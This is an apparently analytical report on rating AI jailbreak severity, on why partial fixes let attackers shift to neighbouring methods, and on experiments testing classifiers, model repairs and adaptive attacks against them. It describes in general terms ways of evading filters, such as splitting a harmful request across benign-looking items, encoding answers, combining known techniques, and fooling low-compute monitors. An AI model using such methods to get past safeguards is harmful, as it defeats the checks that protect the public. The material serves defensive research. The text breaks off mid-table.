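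A finding gets a score on each of four axes. Capability gain and breadth describe what an attacker gets from the jailbreak. Ease of weaponisation and discoverability describe how quickly it could become a problem in the real world.

| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Widely available tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
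| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks does it work for? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does it take to get from the technique to a working attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

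The scale treats hacking skill and skill with language models separately. A jailbreak that produces work impressive to a security expert but takes great patience to operate would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who needs expert knowledge to pick out the suggestions that work still has to supply much of the expertise.

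The assessor adds up the four scores to get a level, unless capability gain is zero. In that case, scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or public the technique is.

An assessor may raise the calculated level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: a single output is dangerous enough to need its own response, the jailbreak combines with other known findings to create a greater risk, or no near-term mitigation exists because the technique exploits a basic capability that will take a long time to patch. The last reason matters most for partial fixes, because a jailbreak that the developer can't repair will continue to help attackers.

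*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes the ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that turns off a model's safeguards across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, while a request that yields only a SQL injection example found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding gave no capability gain and would be rated CJS-0. If it gave access to dangerous parts of Mythos, as the government believed, the capability gain would be high, and the total could be higher still because the researchers found the technique easily. The scale would not have ended the June dispute, but it would have narrowed it to whether any widely available model could do the same, which both sides could test.

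#### The same flaw in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates the zero rule with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in logging software used by a vast number of internet services. The flaw became public in December 2021. In the hypothetical case, someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find this flaw.

Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the vulnerability in December 2021. The capability gain is therefore large, and scoring continues to the other axes. If the technique works only for this one vulnerability, it gets zero for breadth, which keeps the total score down. The assessor could still raise the severity level, because Anthropic gives a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as an example of an output that needs a response by itself.

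Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, and its details are public. The same jailbreak and answer therefore provide no capability gain now, and scoring stops at CJS-0. The model behaved identically in both cases, but the tools already available to attackers have changed, so a severity level needs a date.

### Criticisms and the November proposal

Measuring against existing tools is sensible, but it makes a model's rating depend on how well competing models are protected. FAR.AI found that it could jailbreak two rival models for under $300 each. If an attacker can get the same help from a poorly protected model, a jailbreak of Fable 5 adds little and should score low. Any developer could then treat many of its own flaws as unimportant because another developer's safeguards are worse. Anthropic's draft counts weaker AI models among existing tools but does not make clear whether it means those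 models as sold or after a jailbreak.

0DIN, the company that buys findings about many developers' models, proposed another scoring system in *Jailbreak Evaluation*, which rates a jailbreak as more severe the more models and vendors it affects. The CJS scale doesn't count these, so a technique like the two that CERT/CC documented in 2025, which worked on models from several companies, would get no extra points for that.

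Adding the scores also hides differences between techniques. A secret, difficult and narrow technique with a capability gain of 4 has the same total as one that scores 1 on every axis, though the first might help an expert break into a bank and the second is only mildly worrying in every respect. Assessors can correct this by raising the level, but the result then depends on their judgement, which the scale was meant to make more consistent.

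Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* places the draft in the tradition of CVSS. A high CVSS score does not mean that attackers are likely to use a flaw, and security specialists later developed separate methods for estimating the probability of exploitation and deciding how to respond. By contrast, the CJS scale combines potential harm and likelihood of use in one number. A developer that sees only the final level cannot tell whether a jailbreak could cause severe harm but is unlikely to be used, or could cause modest harm and is already spreading.

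A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero for discoverability, and publishing it raises that to the full score. This is a reasonable measure of risk, because secrecy reduces the immediate danger. But a careful researcher's finding may rank below a similar one that somebody posted online, and the developer may take longer to fix it as a result. Anthropic promises to begin mitigation immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks, but it has set no deadlines for the lower levels.

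The rules are also unclear on jailbreaks that are hard to fix. Moussouris argued that Anthropic couldn't remove the behaviour in Amazon's report without harming defenders. If she is right, the lack of a near-term mitigation is a reason to raise the level, but the zero rule ends the scoring at CJS-0 if weaker models can do the same work. The draft doesn't specify which rule takes precedence, or how to rescore a jailbreak after a partial fix, when the original prompt fails but a variation might succeed.

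A public draft at least lets researchers check a developer's reasoning. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who had objected to hidden grading rules, could now identify the axis on which they disagree with a developer. Anthropic would still score jailbreaks of its own models, and it would often benefit from rating them CJS-0.

*New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a CVSS-style rating system based on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of the four CJS axes. The overlap suggests that the proposal grew out of Anthropic's draft, though it could also have been developed independently.

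The Forum could give a scale wider backing than Anthropic could alone. In June, its executive director listed six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). Anthropic had not named Meta or OpenAI among its partners. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was one of the two models that failed FAR.AI's test, was not on the list.

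## Theory: why closing one method can leave similar ones open

A severity scale rates a single jailbreak, but the benefit of fixing it also depends on what attackers do next. If a similar method gives them the same result for little extra effort, even a complete fix of the reported method prevents little misuse.

### The displacement ratio

The displacement ratio is the rise in successes with neighbouring methods divided by the fall in successes with the blocked one. In an invented example, a developer blocks a method, and attackers' successes with it fall from 100 a week to 10. Their successes with neighbouring methods rise from 40 a week to 85. The blocked method lost 90 successes and the neighbouring methods gained 45, so the ratio is 45 ÷ 90, or 50%. Total successes fall from 140 a week to 95.

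A developer that counted only the blocked method would report a 90% reduction, even though total successes fell by only about a third. At a ratio of 100%, total successes would not have fallen at all. The ratio is negative if neighbouring methods also become less successful, for instance because the fix stops some of them.

Criminologists have a similar measure, the weighted displacement quotient, which compares the change in crime near a targeted area with the change inside it. *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention* (Bowers and Johnson, 2003) introduced it. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing gives a related formula for the net effect. The formula first scales the "before" figures by the change in a comparison area, to remove trends that the police did not cause.

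The correction can matter a great deal. Suppose attacks of every kind were growing by 25% anyway. Without the fix, the blocked method would have reached 125 successes and the others 50. The fix therefore prevented 115 successes by the blocked method and added 35 by the others, for a ratio of 30% and a net reduction of 80. A developer would struggle to find a clean comparison, though, because attackers who leave its model may move to an obvious candidate, another company's model.

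According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement is the exception in crime prevention, and where it occurs it is usually smaller than the gain. The Center cites a review by Guerette and Bowers, who found that benefits spread to untargeted places about as often as crime moved to them. This is a reason not to assume 100% displacement for jailbreaks. But most of that research concerns movement between places, and trying a different prompt is easier than learning to burgle a new neighbourhood.

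### What the next method costs

A simple model of attacker effort explains why the ratio varies. Suppose an attacker is willing to spend 20 hours getting past an AI model's safeguards, and five methods work, taking 2, 3, 10, 40 and 200 hours. Closing the first adds one hour to the attacker's work. Closing the first three leaves no method under 40 hours, so the attacker gives up.

In a hypothetical group of 100 attackers with access to the same invented methods, 50 would spend up to 5 hours, 30 up to 20 hours and 20 up to 100 hours. Each uses the open method that takes the least time and succeeds once.

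| Methods closed | Cheapest open method | Attackers who continue | Displacement ratio of the latest fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 hours | 100 | – |
| First | 3 hours | 100 | 100% |
| First two | 10 hours | 50 | 50% |
| First three | 40 hours | 20 | 40% |

The first fix was necessary because the later ones would have deterred nobody while the two-hour method still worked. But a developer that measured only the first fix would wrongly conclude that fixing jailbreaks is pointless.

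Fixing one method may also make similar methods slower. Suppose the first three methods exploit the same weakness, and the fix for the first makes the second take 25 hours and the third 30. The fastest remaining method now takes 25 hours, so the fix deters 80 of the 100 attackers. The second and third methods still work, however, and a tester with no time limit would report that the developer had failed to stop them.

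The effort each method takes is fixed in this model, but in practice it can fall sharply. If someone publishes a working version of the 40-hour method, other attackers may need only minutes to copy it.

Stronger defences also change the rewards for the attackers who remain. *A Graph-Based Stackelberg Security Game for Trustworthy 6G Disaggregated Architecture* (2026) models attacks on future mobile networks as a game in which the defender moves first and attackers respond. An attacker's payoff from the existing routes is

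ν²Θ² ÷ 2c − F − A

where ν reflects the attacker's capability or the value of the target, Θ is the yield of the routes under the current defence, c is the cost of effort, F is the cost of developing the attack and A is the expected cost of being identified. Halving Θ cuts the first term to a quarter. If that term was 100 and the two fixed costs total 30, the payoff drops from 70 to −5 and this attacker stops. A more capable attacker whose first term was 400 still gains 70.

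The capable attacker now has more reason to invent a new method. In the jailbreak example, a new one-hour method saves an attacker one hour while the two-hour method is open, but 39 hours once the fastest remaining method takes 40. A series of good fixes could therefore reduce the number of attackers but lead those who remain to put more effort into new methods.

### How many methods are left

The value of a fix also depends on how many other methods exist. In *The Undiscovered*, Geer (2015) asks whether software flaws are sparse or dense. He writes that removing one flaw out of six is a real improvement, but removing one out of six thousand has no detectable value.

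Geer suggests estimating the total number of flaws the way biologists estimate the number of frogs in a pond. They catch and mark some frogs, release them, and see what share of a second catch is marked. For jailbreaks, two teams could search the same model independently. If the first team finds 20 methods, the second finds 15, and five are on both lists, the first team has found a third of the second team's methods. This suggests that its 20 methods are about a third of the total, or roughly 60 in all. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy ones. The teams would also have to agree on when two similar prompts count as one method.

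A second approach is to track how quickly people find new flaws as developers fix the known ones. A steady rate might mean that flaws are too dense for fixes to reduce their number noticeably. AISI's repeated successes against GPT-5.6 don't show whether the rate was steady, because OpenAI has not published how long each round took.

*Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (Eric Rescorla, 2004) cites a theoretical argument by Anderson that having many flaws, each unlikely to be found, favours the attacker, because the defender has to find all of them and the attacker needs only one. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that deployed software always contains more undiscovered flaws, but quotes the security writer Bruce Schneier on why removing the many easy ones still greatly improves security. The model supports this, since a thousand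 methods that each take 200 hours would not help any of the 100 attackers in the table.

### The limit on filters that judge items one at a time

Some neighbouring methods may remain open because of how a filter works. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, studied "pointwise" filters, which judge each training example or each exchange with the model separately. Their argument needs two assumptions:

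- The provider allows some harmless tasks that involve harmful text, such as classifying or translating it.
- The model's normal answers vary in consistent ways, for example in their wording.

Both are realistic. A company that moderates a forum needs a model that can label threats, and language models rarely phrase every answer identically.

Under these conditions, an attacker can assemble a fine-tuning attack entirely from exchanges that an honest customer might have had. The harmful information lies in the pattern across the exchanges, not in any one of them. Similarly, an examiner can detect copying only by comparing exam papers, because each paper could be an honest student's work. However accurate a pointwise filter is on single exchanges, it must either pass the attacker's exchanges or block the same ones when honest customers submit them.

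Davies and colleagues argue that a defender who uses only pointwise filters cannot win. This is a stronger claim than the one Halawi and colleagues made about their disguised training data, since they expected attackers and defenders to keep overtaking each other. Davies and colleagues tested their attack only on multiple-choice questions and do not consider it the most practical one. Their work establishes that this type of defence has a gap, but it does not show that criminals will find the gap worth using.

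### Filters with less computing power than the model

A provider usually wants its filter to use much less computation than the model, since the filter has to check every request. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference can be enough to defeat a filter. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which seal a message so that opening it takes a set amount of computation. A model with enough time can open the message, but a much faster filter cannot distinguish the sealed request from a harmless one.

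The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, that someone has built the model to open them, and that the filter cannot see inside the model. Ball and colleagues accept that this model's behavior is contrived, but point out that contrived flaws sometimes become real. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain by using a weakness that had seemed purely theoretical. The proof is most worrying for a company that puts its own filter around another developer's model. The model's developer can also monitor its internal activity, as OpenAI does with its activation classifiers.

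Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, consider training and filtering together. They assume that safety training makes harmful answers less likely but never impossible. They also assume that the filter can query the model only a limited number of times before selecting an answer. They give proof sketches for three main theorems:

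1. Harmful answers survive training. If a harmful answer has a probability of one in a thousand and training makes it a thousand times less likely, the probability is one in a million, which is still above zero.
2. Some models' harmful answers depend on a hidden feature that no efficient filter can detect from outside. This requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and on which much of cryptography depends.
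3. For some types of harm, a filter that learns only summary statistics from m queries leaves a harmful share of at least roughly d/m, where d measures how complex the harmful category is. Ten times as many queries would reduce this minimum to a tenth.

The minimum harm described by the third theorem therefore shrinks with effort. In the accompanying experiments, however, the share of harmful answers levelled off. With one filter on a small Llama model, it fell from 42% with one query to 28% with 16, but only to 26% with 64. That filter chose among answers by looking for keywords, so it would keep missing harmful answers without those words however many it sampled. This weakness may explain the levelling off better than the theorem does.

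The results also depend on the filter having to return one of the model's answers. A filter that can send a standard refusal instead can eliminate harmful answers by refusing everything, but this would make the model useless. The theorems do not show how many honest requests a developer must refuse to reach a given level of safety, which is the practical question.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) show in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that, if a model can produce any finite text, a filter can block everything forbidden and pass everything permitted exactly when the rule is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always gives the right verdict. A ban on a list of phrases is decidable, but a rule against every program that would ever perform a harmful action is not.

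Amer and colleagues stress that this does not set a minimum for the average error, so a filter could still be right almost every time. But a low average error offers little protection if attackers choose the cases the filter gets wrong. They show that the expected loss per use is at least α × σ × λ, where α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker succeeds and λ is the least damage a success causes. If one user in 10,000 is an attacker, one attack in five succeeds and each success does at least $1 million of damage, the expected loss is at least $20 per use, even if the filter is perfect for everyone else.

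### Defences outside these limits

| Result | Main assumptions | Conclusion | Defences outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davies and colleagues | The filter judges items separately; normal answers vary; harmless tasks may contain harmful text | An attack can consist entirely of normal-looking items | Comparing many items, account history, restricting who may fine-tune |
| Ball and colleagues | A fast filter cannot see inside a specially built model | Some harmful prompts look the same as innocent ones | Monitoring the model's internal activity, account checks, access limits |
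| Dutt and colleagues | Training never removes an answer; the filter selects from the model's answers after limited queries | Some harmful answers remain possible | Refusing outright, removing knowledge from the model, access limits |
| Amer and colleagues | Any text is a possible answer; the rule is undecidable | No filter is free of errors | Limiting the length of answers, stopping listed actions as an agent attempts them |

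Monitoring across requests gives a provider information that no single item contains. It can still fail. Davies and colleagues found that an attacker can vary the pattern to make it harder to spot, and a busy account may hold many unrelated requests. Account history helps most when failed attempts raise flags, as AISI's did in the 2025 biological tests. An attack made only of normal-looking items would produce no more flags than honest use.

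Access limits, by contrast, do not require the provider to recognise harmful content. When OpenAI restricted GPT-4 fine-tuning to trusted partners, for example, it lowered α, the chance that a user is an attacker. An attacker with a stolen or dishonestly obtained account would still get around the limit.

Developers can also control an AI agent's actions instead of its text. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on a fixed list of actions if it sees every action and can stop it before it happens. This could stop an agent from deleting files, but not a chatbot from explaining how to make a weapon, because in that case the answer itself is harmful.

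### How the speed of a fix limits a jailbreak's use

A developer that cannot close every method may still be able to close each one quickly. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes this in a model of an AI assistant's total risk. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk stays below a stated level. This one concerns novices with less than $30,000 who would need at least two weeks of work to cause large-scale harm.

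The hypothetical developer estimates the risk in four steps:

1. A red team tries to get a set of harmful requests answered, and the developer records how long each member takes. When a member would have lost an account, the developer adds the time needed to obtain another.
2. Experts estimate how a novice's chance of success would grow with time if the assistant had no safeguards.
3. The developer adds the time spent on evading safeguards. A novice who needs r answers and can use Q per day takes r/Q days without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) days with them, where E(r) is the total evasion time.
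4. The developer compares the result with estimates of how long such people are willing to keep trying.

How quickly the developer fixes jailbreaks affects E(r). In the example, the developer retrains the assistant and its classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. Experts judge that a novice can use at most three answers a day, because each one leads to other work. A jailbreak that lasts one day therefore provides at most three useful answers.

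In an invented example, a project needs 60 answers and would take 20 days without safeguards. Finding a jailbreak takes two days, during which the attacker makes no other progress. The attacker gives up after 30 days.

| Time until each jailbreak is fixed | Jailbreaks needed | Days searching | Total days | Does the attacker finish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fixed | 1 | 2 | 22 | Yes |
| 7 days | 3 | 6 | 26 | Yes |
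| 24 hours | 20 | 40 | 60 | No |

The 24-hour fix succeeds here only because each new jailbreak takes as long to find as the first. If the fixes are partial and the attacker can adapt the old jailbreak in six hours, the other 19 take less than five days in total, and the attacker finishes the project in about 27 days. A fast fix that blocks only the reported wording may protect less than the table suggests.

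Clymer and colleagues propose a way to test for this. When someone finds a jailbreak, the developer would create several variations and give them to different members of the red team, to see how well rapid patching works against each.

The 24-hour schedule also depends on the developer noticing the jailbreak, through its classifiers, a bounty report or a public post. The published cases were slower. Google took months to respond to the Fun-tuning report, and Anthropic took weeks to return Fable 5 to service.

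In addition to daily patching, the safety case gives the developer a month to correct a deployment whose estimated risk is approaching the limit, if necessary by restricting access. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because novices still needed time to complete their projects. They assumed that the jailbreak would not prompt more people to attempt such projects, which is doubtful if news of it spreads widely.

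The limit of three useful answers a day matters just as much. If attackers knew all 60 questions in advance, they could collect the answers in one afternoon, and a fix that night would come too late. The model also excludes harms that need only a few requests or a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave as an open problem. It therefore suits a long biological project better than a cyberattack where one answer provides a reusable tool.

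### Predictions that evidence could contradict

These models are useful only if observations could count against them. They lead to several predictions:

- When many cheap methods exist, the first fix should displace almost everyone and later fixes should displace fewer people. A low displacement ratio after the first fix would mean that attackers give up more easily than the cost model assumes.
- If fixes use up the cheap methods, equally skilled testers with the same access should need more time in each round. If the time stays the same after many fixes, cheap methods are probably too numerous for individual fixes to matter.
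- A fix aimed at a shared weakness should make neighbouring methods less successful, including ones the developer did not use when designing it. If their success rates do not change, the methods do not share that weakness or the fix did not reach it.
- Monitoring across requests should catch attacks that single-item filters miss. If both catch the same attacks, the limit that Davies and colleagues describe matters little in practice.
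- Faster fixes should prevent more long projects than short ones. If long projects continue at the same rate, attackers are probably collecting answers in advance, adapting old jailbreaks cheaply or using jailbreaks that the developer has not noticed.

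## Experiments: how far a fix extends beyond the reported attack

Developers rarely publish how a fix to a live service performs against anything except the reported attack. Researchers can measure this by building a defence against certain attacks, then testing it on variants of those attacks, other kinds of attack, and harmless requests it should allow. The results depend heavily on whether the attacker can adapt to the defence.

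### Learning a class of attacks from one example

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers should focus less on building an unbreakable defence and more on noticing new jailbreaks and blocking them quickly. The researchers tested this idea on GPT-4o and two small open models, each with a classifier that screened users' requests. For each of six published families of attacks, they showed the defence a few successful examples, then measured the success rate of new attacks of the same form and of a variant they had prepared in advance.

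The best of their five methods has three steps:

1. The developer collects at least one successful jailbreak from each family.
2. A language model writes 1,000 similar jailbreaks per family, aimed at other harmful requests.
3. The developer trains the classifier on all of these, together with ordinary harmless requests.

With one example per family, this method cut the success rate by an average of 99.6% on attacks of the same form and 93.6% on the variants. If 1,000 attacks of each kind had worked before, about four attacks of the same form and 64 variants would still work.

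Without the generated examples, the success rate across both kinds of attack was 12%, compared with about 1.3% when the classifier trained on the full set. Another method, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules, also did well on attacks of the same form, but its performance dropped much more on the variants.

False refusals rose only slightly on a public collection of ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The test probably understates the increase, because the classifier had also trained on harmless requests from the same collection.

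These results support Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks. But the researchers chose the variants in advance, and nobody tried to defeat the finished classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the system adapts may be able to design attacks that get around it. Their approach, like the daily patching in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, depends on the developer noticing jailbreaks quickly and works best against long projects.

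### Repairs inside the model and their side effects

In *ASGUARD*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) tried to repair the model itself, which a classifier leaves unchanged. They targeted a jailbreak that relies on a small grammatical change to the request. They compared successful jailbreak attempts with failed ones to identify the attention heads (components that pass information between the words of a text) most involved in the model's failure to refuse. They damped these heads while training the model to refuse, then removed the damping.

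The experiments tested four open models. The false refusals in the table come from harmless prompts that are hard for models to distinguish from harmful ones, so the rates in everyday use would be much lower. MMLU is a standard exam of general knowledge.

| Model | Attack success, before → after | False refusals, before → after | MMLU score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% → 8% | 28.9% → 66.8% | 68.2 → 68.2 |
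| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% → 8% | 12.9% → 70.5% | 74.2 → 74.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% → 19% | 70.5% → 88.0% | 72.2 → 72.2 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% → 9% | 43.5% → 69.2% | 60.5 → 60.6 |

The repair made the targeted attack much less successful and left general knowledge intact, but false refusals rose on every model. At least one model refused five times as many difficult harmless prompts, so the repair changed much more than the response to one jailbreak, although Park and colleagues describe it as surgical. It was still more selective than some alternatives. When they simply trained Qwen on a large share of refusals, the attack stopped working altogether, but the model refused 98.5% of the harmless prompts.

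The repair also made the Llama model more resistant to two attacks it had not been trained on. The success rate of one fell from 15% to 1%, and the other fell from 30% to 15%. When the researchers repaired the model specifically against the second attack, the rate was only slightly lower, at 13%. The original repair may have fixed a weakness that all three attacks share, or it may have made the model more likely to refuse anything that looks dangerous, which would reduce the success of almost any attack. The second explanation is hard to rule out because false refusals also rose.

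In *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) designed a test that separates these possibilities more clearly. They collected 400 cases in which open models had given usable answers to harmful requests. A language model then wrote 29 related requests for each request they tested. Nineteen were harmful variants, such as rewordings, translations and misspellings. Five were harmless requests with the same structure, and five were harmless requests that reused the dangerous words. A precise repair would make the model refuse the original and its 19 harmful variants while still answering the other ten.

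The researchers applied four repair methods to four small models. All four methods adjust a model's internal activations while it runs. Each cell below shows the percentage of harmful requests the model refused, followed by the percentage of harmless ones it answered. Higher is better for both.

| Repair method | Qwen 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 / 98.6 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 31.2 / 97.1 | 18.2 / 98.8 |
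| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 94.2 | 73.2 / 95.8 | 87.7 / 73.8 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 84.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.6 / 86.7 |
| AST | 95.6 / 66.8 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 82.4 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 58.5 / 76.8 |

A fix can sometimes avoid heavy side effects. AST and AdaSteer made Gemma refuse almost the same share of harmful requests, but Gemma answered only 28.4% of harmless requests under AST, compared with 86.7% under AdaSteer. No method was reliably precise. AdaSteer did well on Gemma and Mistral but made Llama refuse about a third of the harmless requests.

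A developer that checks a repaired model only with a general exam such as MMLU can miss this damage. With CAST, Llama's MMLU score fell by only 0.07 points, while the share of harmless neighbours it answered fell by 26.3 points.

Before any repair, the models already refused between 18% and 40% of the harmful set, even though each original request had produced a harmful answer. Small changes in wording had made many of the requests fail. A reporter who retests a jailbreak with slightly different wording and gets a refusal could therefore credit the developer with a fix that doesn't exist.

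PatchBench tests a repair only on prompts close to the one that failed. Its harmful variants reword the same request, so a high score does not show that the repair would stop a different technique.

### Human attackers against Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers, which screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, have undergone much longer tests. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block. Graders decide whether an attack has worked by comparing the answer with a list of points that a full answer would contain, as described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). A vague or wrong answer therefore doesn't count as a success just because the model didn't refuse.

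*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from two classes of attack that got past the earlier system. One scattered a harmful request among harmless material, and the other disguised the model's answer. The earlier system used separate classifiers for requests and answers, so neither could assess the two together. Anthropic's researchers replaced it with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer alongside the request. They then built two successors that need less compute. One is a two-stage system in which a small classifier passes suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The other, the production system, does the first check with a probe that reads the model's internal activations.

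Participants in a bounty programme tried to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight dangerous questions. The researchers counted an attack as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The last column shows the share of real users' requests that each system refused or would have refused.

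| System | Attempts | Serious vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Attacks that answered all eight | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 5 | 0 | 0.050% |

In these experiments, the change from the earlier system to the exchange classifier came closest to a real repair of a shared weakness. It halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities and cut refusals of real traffic by about half. The exchange classifier needed 50% more computing power than the earlier system, but the later production system needed only 3.5% as much as the earlier system.

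The counts are small, so the differences between the newer systems are weak evidence that one is better than another. If vulnerabilities turn up at random, a production system no better than the two-stage one would still have at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about half the time. The evidence that the newer systems are better than the earlier one is much stronger. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in about a million attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the earlier system's rate. A gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers changed the questions and the rewards between tests.

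The zeros also apply only to bounty participants. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Attackers who respond to the defence

Bounty participants can adjust their attacks as they go, but designers of most published defences use easier tests, often a fixed list of known attacks or a standard attack program that ignores how the defence works. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences with methods tuned to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12, although the original papers had reported success rates near zero for most of them.

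The defences varied widely in design, but the outcome was similar:

- Two defences that add protective instructions to the prompt held prompt injections to as little as 1% on a standard test. The adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.
- A model trained to resist prompt injection went from 2% to 96%.
- Three of four separate filters failed more than 90% of the time. The fourth failed 71% of the time.
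- The two defences aimed mainly at jailbreaks let through 96% to 100% of attacks.

Park and colleagues also tested Circuit Breakers, one of the two jailbreak defences. It reduced the grammatical jailbreak's success rate on Llama from 42% to 0%, but the model then refused 84.8% of the difficult harmless prompts. It failed 100% of the time against the adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues. The two teams used different test questions and may have used different versions of the defence, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, they show how a defence can stop one known attack completely and give almost no protection against an attacker who is free to change the method.

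People were even more effective than the programs. More than 500 took part in an online contest. With limited feedback from the system, they collectively succeeded on every task in a shared set, while an automated search succeeded on 69%. The automated attack on the filters received each filter's confidence score after every attempt, an advantage few criminals would have.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to learn whether each defence could fail, not how much effort it would take. They also tested each defence mostly by itself. OpenAI and Anthropic combine several layers and can close accounts, so an attack success rate above 90% against one published filter doesn't apply to their services. The researchers still consider filters useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers.

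### New jailbreaks from old techniques

An attacker may not need to adapt if familiar techniques still work in combination. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, describe the tests behind FAR.AI's comparison of four leading models. They assembled 67 techniques, mostly from published papers, code and online forums, and rewrote most of them because they expected providers to have blocked the exact wording of widely shared prompts. They therefore assumed that the providers' fixes were partial.

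The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by experts. They called a combination universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
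| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Grok's 385 jailbreaks probably exploit a smaller number of flaws. The experts succeeded most in the areas where random search had already done well, which suggests that they were exploiting the same weak points more efficiently. If so, a few well-chosen repairs could block many combinations. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness the team found belongs to a known class that other developers already defend against.

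Experts found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, the newer model had about as many or more, and random search found more in the newer model overall. This would fit a fix aimed only at biology, but Timm and colleagues don't establish what the developer changed.

Finding no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is encouraging, but the search was limited. The techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, of which the researchers tested 1,000 at random. If those were a fair sample, up to about 0.3% of all combinations, or 300,000, could still be universal jailbreaks. The researchers also left out methods that adjust an attack in response to the model's behaviour. AISI's testers, who could adjust their attacks, found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round against GPT-5.6.

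### How much a remaining jailbreak is worth

A jailbreak that gets past the safeguards may still degrade the model's answers so much that they are useless. A partial fix that left only jailbreaks of this kind would prevent a lot of harm. In a test by Cunningham and colleagues, one attack cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another cut it to 49%.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) have since found that this loss shrinks as models improve. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models, asked harmless biology and science questions, and measured how much of its normal score each model lost. For every jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1%, while Claude Opus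 4.6 lost 7.7% at its maximum reasoning setting.

Much of the difference came from jailbreaks that disguise text with a code, because Haiku often could not decode the question and the Opus models usually could. With maximum reasoning, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 also outscored a normal Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all five tests. A partial fix that pushes attackers towards clumsier methods therefore protects less with each generation of models.

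The researchers also checked which jailbreaks got 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's current classifier on three protected models.

| Jailbreak | Requests that got past the classifier | Capability lost |
|---|---|---|
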